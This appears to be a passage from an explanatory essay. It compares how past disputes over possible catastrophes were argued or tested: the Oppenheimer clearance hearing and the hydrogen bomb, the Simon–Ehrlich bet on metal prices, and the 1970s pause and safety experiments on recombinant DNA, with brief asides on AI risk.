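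Institutional interests as well as personal dislike drove the campaign against Oppenheimer. He had helped write a report urging the military to depend less on strategic nuclear weapons, and therefore less on the Air Force's big bombers. Air Force leaders, who had a budget and a mission to defend, then began looking into his left-wing past.

### The hearing

Strauss became chairman of the commission in July 1953 and soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of spying for the Soviet Union, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and a three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954.

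The proceedings were unfair in ways that the board's members may not have known about. According to *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018), Strauss arranged for the FBI to tap the phone of Oppenheimer's lawyer, and Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, received the contents of the private conversations. In *The Oppenheimer hearings (Part 2)*, Teller recalled Strauss telling him privately that he wanted to prevent the investigation, but if Strauss did say that, he didn't act on it.

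Robb also questioned Oppenheimer about the 1949 report. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he got Oppenheimer to admit that the majority's statement opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The report was secret advice that the government had asked for, and Oppenheimer now had to answer for it in a case about whether the government could trust him.

All eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But five other supporters of the bomb, including Bradbury and the mathematician John von Neumann, testified for him, so people who disagreed with him about the bomb didn't necessarily distrust him.

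In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller said he had always assumed that Oppenheimer was loyal. But he found Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He also argued that with Oppenheimer's moral support after the war, America could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier. Bethe, who defended Oppenheimer, had already disputed this in 1952, writing that the successful design came from an unpredictable inspiration of Teller's that more staff would not have hastened. Teller himself thought the design had followed naturally from earlier work.

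Later in life, Teller said he had intended to clear Oppenheimer until Robb showed him part of Oppenheimer's testimony just before Teller took the stand. That account is hard to reconcile with what Teller had told the FBI two years before the hearing. He told Web of Stories that he regretted how he had handled the question, but thought he couldn't have said less under oath.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. At the end of June the commissioners upheld that result four to one, citing "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character. Smyth dissented. The commission had meanwhile published the 992-page transcript, and the Federation of American Scientists complained because the board had assured witnesses that the commission would not publish it. Many physicists shunned Teller afterwards.

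In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says* (2022) quotes her finding that the commission's leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy". Her order corrected an injustice but did not settle whether Oppenheimer was right about the bomb.

### How much the feud changed

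Some historians think the feud deprived the government of a cautious adviser and taught others to be less frank. The events of 1954 give this some support. That March, an American test with over a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb spread fallout over Japanese fishermen, killing one. President Eisenhower seriously considered proposing a halt to such tests, but he gave up the idea on 23 June because the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed it. In 1952 Oppenheimer had sat on a panel that recommended banning these tests, but by the time Eisenhower was ready to consider a halt, Oppenheimer was days away from losing his clearance.

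The hearing gave other advisers a reason to hold back, but it is harder to show that they did, because people who keep quiet seldom leave a record of it. Strauss had welcomed such caution in 1950, when he told the FBI's director that the Fuchs case would make physicists "very careful of what they say publicly".

But the feud can't explain why America built the hydrogen bomb. Truman approved it four years before the hearing, when Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee and could argue his case to Acheson in person. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side made a decisive difference, since Truman and Acheson already feared facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without one of their own. The 1952 panel found no support in Washington either, even though Oppenheimer was a member. Even in 1954, the Joint Chiefs would presumably have opposed a test ban no matter who was advising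 the president.

Soviet competition may have made the bomb likely but not inevitable. McGeorge Bundy, the 1952 panel's secretary, argued in The New York Review of Books that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, because neither ever asked the other about an alternative. Herbert York, though he had been Livermore's first director, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers were basically correct. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after America's first deliverable one. That lead suggests America had time to offer a mutual pledge and wait for an answer. It supports Fermi and Rabi better than Oppenheimer, who would have renounced the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did.

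Secrecy probably did more than personal hostility to keep that offer from being considered. In a poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement, 73% supported building the bomb, but people were almost evenly divided over whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, after Bethe, Einstein and others had spoken out, 68% wanted to try for international control first. But more than 60% expected the attempt to fail, so an open debate might only have delayed the bomb.

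## Two disputes that were put to a test: the Ehrlich and Simon bet, and recombinant DNA

Truman's advisers could only argue about whether a hydrogen bomb would make Americans safer, because they had no way to test it. In two disputes of the 1970s and 1980s, people who disagreed about a possible catastrophe found something they could measure. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, and Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, bet on the price of metals. Molecular biologists who feared that their experiments might spread cancer tested the risk by feeding the suspect bacteria to mice.

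### A doomster and a boomster

Ehrlich became famous with *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller that predicted enormous famines. Simon, who had once run a mail-order business, called Ehrlich and his colleagues "false prophets". *Bully for Earth*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times column, described Ehrlich as the chief guru of the "doomsters" and Simon as the chief guru of the "boomsters".

Ehrlich reasoned that the Earth holds a limited amount of any metal. If more people use more of it every year, it must eventually become scarce and expensive.

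Simon thought this ignored what people do when prices rise. In *Luck or insight*, a defence of Simon, Pooley and Tupy (2020) list four responses: people use less, look for new supplies, recycle, and invent substitutes. When ivory became expensive, for example, manufacturers began making billiard balls from an early plastic. Simon expected such responses to bring prices below where they had started. He welcomed population growth because more people meant more inventors.

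Both theories allow for prices to rise for a while, but they differ on what happens next, so the outcome of a bet on which is right depends heavily on how long the bet runs.

### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich had once said that, if he were a gambler, he would bet at even odds that England would be gone by 2000. Simon said he would take that bet, but he also proposed a more practical one, $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive "in the long run". Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted the second offer, and Simon then cut the stake to $1,000.

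Ehrlich's side chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) compares Simon's side of the bet to a short sale, in which an investor sells something he doesn't own, hoping its price will fall. Simon's possible loss had no limit, while Ehrlich's side could lose only the value of the metals.

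By 1990 all five metals had become cheaper in real terms. The prices of tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60% and copper by around 20%, while nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). That October Simon received a cheque for $576.07 in the mail with no note, Kestenbaum (2014) reports.

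The size of the cheque makes sense if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. Pooley and Tupy put the fall in the basket's real price at 36%, or $360 on the original $1,000. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so $360 in 1980 dollars was about $569 in 1990 dollars, which is within rounding error of the cheque. Metals that had kept up with inflation would have cost $1,580 in 1990, but these cost about $1,010, so the basket's cash price had hardly changed in ten years.

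### Other decades

Simon won, but he may have been lucky with the dates. *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of Sabin's history of the dispute (2013), notes that 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) works out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Pooley and Tupy repeated the exercise up to 2019 but measured prices by how many hours a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the metals.

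| Calculation | Ten-year periods | Share won by Ehrlich |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiel and colleagues, prices after inflation | 99 | 61.6% |
| Pooley and Tupy, prices in hours of work | 110 | 45.8% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | 73 | 30.1% |

The first row uses the terms the two men agreed on, so it best shows whether Simon was lucky. The second row changes the bet by measuring prices in hours of work. Suppose a metal's price rises 10% faster than inflation while wages rise 20% faster. Ehrlich would win the original bet, but Simon would win the new one, because a worker could buy the metal with about 8% fewer hours of work. Hours of work are a sensible measure of how well off people are, but a worse measure of whether metals are becoming scarce, because wages can rise for reasons unrelated to metals.

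The third row is based on a clause in the contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date. But Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war, which presumably removes much of the commodity boom of the 2000s. Kiel and colleagues found that the decade ending in 2008 was the best for Ehrlich.

These percentages are all less precise than they look because the ten-year periods overlap. The period from 1900 to 1910 shares nine years with the period from 1901 to 1911, and a century contains only ten separate decades. Winning 61.6% of the periods is therefore roughly like winning six coin tosses out of ten.

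The choice of metals mattered too. Emmett and Grabowski conclude that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully, using what he could have known in 1980. But Kirchner found in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would also have won the 1980s bet with a basket of 42 commodities, so his win didn't depend on an odd choice of five.

Prices over a century are more useful than any of these calculations. The real prices of the five metals are close to what they were in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. That is hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's theory and fits Simon's better. But it doesn't quite support Simon's stronger claim that each shortage leaves a resource cheaper than before, unless one measures the price in hours of work.

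### What the bet left out

Losing the bet did not change Ehrlich's mind. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows quoted him in a column comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still thought the metals would become more expensive, but called that a minor point. He was more worried about the planet's declining capacity to absorb what people do to it.

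The bet did miss most of what the two men disagreed about, though this sounds like an excuse coming from Ehrlich, who had agreed to the terms. It didn't cover famine, the subject of his best-known prediction, or clean air and a stable climate, which aren't sold on a market. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), an essay a friend wrote just after Ehrlich died in March 2026, argues that this is why he was right in the end. A shortage of copper raises its price and rewards whoever finds more, but damage to the climate creates no such incentive unless a government puts a price on it. The essay also reports that Ehrlich admitted he had known too little economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets bring prices down.

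The argument about markets is sound, but Ehrlich's forecasts were still wrong. He centred his case on famine, and food production kept pace with the growing population.

In May 1995 Simon challenged environmentalists to bet on any trend in material human welfare. The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider answered by offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to get worse, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the number of surviving species. Simon refused, saying it was like answering a bet on athletes' performances at the next Olympics with one on the condition of the track.

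Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15, but he had a point about some of them. One was that people in developing countries would have less firewood each, which could mean hardship or a switch to gas. He had less excuse for refusing to bet on temperature, since a hotter climate can plainly hurt people. The two sides never agreed on a measure of welfare, so there was no second bet.

### How the quarrel affected public argument

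Sabin thinks Ehrlich and Simon made each other's arguments worse, because each had an eager audience and would concede nothing. In 1994, when the world had 5.5 billion people, Ehrlich and his co-authors wrote that the ideal number was 1.5 to 2 billion. Simon claimed that people would learn to make copper from other metals and that the population could grow for thousands of years.

Simon also liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner. Sabin replies that this was partly because environmentalists' warnings had led to laws, including limits on lead in petrol and on car exhaust. A warning can look mistaken afterwards because people acted on it. Nobody can defend the famine forecasts that way, because the population kept growing and people ate better anyway.

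Sabin thinks the quarrel did the most harm to the debate about climate change. Conservatives often cited the bet, and Ehrlich's failed forecasts gave them a reason to distrust the next warning from environmental scientists. The judge Richard Posner wrote that by "repeatedly crying wolf" Ehrlich had helped people who considered environmentalism a lunatic movement. According to Kestenbaum, Sabin wondered whether the bet had made the debate worse by letting the two extremes frame it.

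Sabin may overstate how much Ehrlich and Simon shaped the climate debate. Fossil fuel companies paid for a good deal of the doubt about climate science, as he himself says, and they would have had the same motive if the two men had never met. *Betting on Humanity's Future*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects instead that Sabin blames the two equally when Simon's predictions were mostly right and Ehrlich's mostly wrong. That is fair on food and metals, but it doesn't apply to climate change, where Simon's confidence that problems leave people better off gave them little reason to act.

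Ehrlich's mistakes also had consequences beyond his reputation. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, December 2026) attacked a scientific journal for a tribute that called him a visionary without mentioning that he had wanted America to help India sterilise men by force. The harm a false alarm does depends on what the people raising it ask others to do, though those who warn of catastrophe often say it is small compared with the harm of missing a real threat.

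### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan at a course he was teaching and telephoned Berg, alarmed that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment.

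The problem became more urgent in 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to insert foreign DNA into bacteria that would then copy it. The method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. This second kind included the experiment Berg had postponed.

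Researchers seem to have kept to the pause. It was easier to keep because the letter named particular experiments and nobody yet sold anything made with recombinant DNA. The companies that discussed slowing AI in September 2026, by contrast, had vast revenues at stake.

### From Asilomar to the federal guidelines

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what should follow the pause. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted to end the pause without new rules. Others disagreed about which experiments were dangerous, and they had almost no data. Lawyers then explained that laboratories might be liable if somebody fell ill, which made rules more attractive.

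The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical barriers. For riskier work, they would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an idea that the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted. The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the plan into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to sealed laboratories with airlocks at P4. For many experiments they also required a weakened strain of bacteria, of which no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so spilling one might leave ten survivors, while spilling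 ten litres might leave 100,000. This helps explain why the guidelines restricted larger cultures.

The geneticist Roy Curtiss took far longer than expected to build such a strain. It needed nutrients that are rare outside a laboratory, and bile killed it.

### Cambridge, Watson and Chargaff

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing about a P3 laboratory that Harvard was planning there. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been fighting the university for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. Two Harvard scientists, the Nobel laureate George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard, publicly opposed the laboratory, while their colleagues Matthew Meselson and Mark Ptashne publicly defended the work.

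The council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier research and appointed a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the question. The board questioned scientists from both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law in February. The result was better than Vellucci's grudge would have suggested. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the local rules evidently didn't drive the work away.

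The scientists were often ruder than the residents. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, mocked Asilomar as the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". In a letter to *Science* in June 1976, he asked why anyone would choose a bacterium that lives inside people, and warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". Chargaff had resented Watson and Crick for decades, but his question about the bacterium was a good one, and researchers could test it.

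Watson and Robert Sinsheimer of Caltech changed their minds in opposite directions, neither with much new data. Watson came to call the dangers imaginary and wrote that people would do better to worry about dynamite or drunken drivers. Sinsheimer, who had once looked forward to genetic engineering, wanted the work confined to a few high-security laboratories.

### Volunteers and mice

Chargaff had asked, in part, whether escaped bacteria would settle in people. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had spent decades in culture. When British researchers had volunteers swallow it, it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and the chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported that they didn't think K-12 could accidentally become an epidemic germ. Some participants complained that his summary was too reassuring,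 because K-12 might still pass foreign DNA to hardier bacteria before it died.

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH designed an experiment to test the fear that had started the dispute. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. It infects mice in tiny doses and isn't known to harm people, so mice could safely stand in for humans. They put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former centre of germ warfare research. They then checked the mice's blood for antibodies, which would appear if the viral DNA had left the bacteria and started an infection.

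None of the mice that swallowed the bacteria became infected. When the researchers cut the viral DNA back out and injected it, it infected mice, so the DNA still worked and the test could detect it. Some other injections also caused infections, especially when two copies of the viral DNA lay end to end, which allows a complete virus to form. Even these were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

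When the results appeared in 1979, critics cited those infections as evidence that recombinant DNA could carry a virus in a new way. They were right, but laboratories already handled the ordinary virus, which was much more dangerous to a mouse. A better objection was that Martin and Rowe had tested only one virus in one weakened bacterium, which provided little evidence about toxins or other hosts.

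The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, when it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest levels of containment. The mouse experiments were only one reason for this. Biologists had also discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so bacteria given a random piece of animal DNA would seldom make a working protein from it. Money was another reason, as Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974 and Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Scientists had also lobbied against bills in Congress that would have turned the guidelines into law, and none passed. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria, and no known epidemic has come from such bacteria since.

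### Who set the agenda

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Journalists attended, but the organisers chose the participants and limited the discussion to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and whether anyone should alter human genes.

The organisers had a practical reason for this, since 140 people were unlikely to agree on the ethics of altering humans in four days. But leaving out weapons looks bad in hindsight. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics, a deliberate version of one of the two experiments in the 1974 letter. A discussion at Asilomar probably wouldn't have stopped a government willing to break a treaty, but it might have prompted other governments to look harder. Chargaff's question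 of whether scientists had the right to make new forms of life also remained open, and experiments on mice couldn't have answered it.

### A price and a mechanism

Simon and Ehrlich bet on metal prices as a stand-in for scarcity. Prices also respond to recessions, wars and cartels, so either man could have won over a particular decade even if his theory was wrong. Suppose a reader in 1980 thought the two theories equally likely, and gave prices a 60% chance of falling over ten years if Simon was right and a 40% chance if Ehrlich was. Simon's win should have raised her confidence in his theory only from 50% to 60%.

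Martin and Rowe directly tested the mechanism people feared. Suppose the same reader thinks it equally likely that swallowed bacteria can or can't pass on the virus, and that if they can, there is only a 5% chance that every mouse escapes infection. If no mouse is infected, she should become about 95% confident that the bacteria can't pass it on. The numbers are invented, but they show why a small experiment could matter more than a famous bet. Forecasting questions about AI risk have the same problem as the bet when they concern an early sign of danger that both sides consider weak evidence.

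The bet had one advantage over the injection experiments, whose results critics and defenders of recombinant DNA could interpret differently. Simon and Ehrlich had agreed in writing what would count as winning, so nobody could dispute that Ehrlich had lost.

Ehrlich couldn't have tested his fears the way the biologists tested theirs. A virus in a mouse is a reasonable model of a virus in a person, and a sealed laboratory can contain the experiment if it goes badly. Ehrlich feared what billions of people would do to the planet, and no small, contained experiment could reproduce that.
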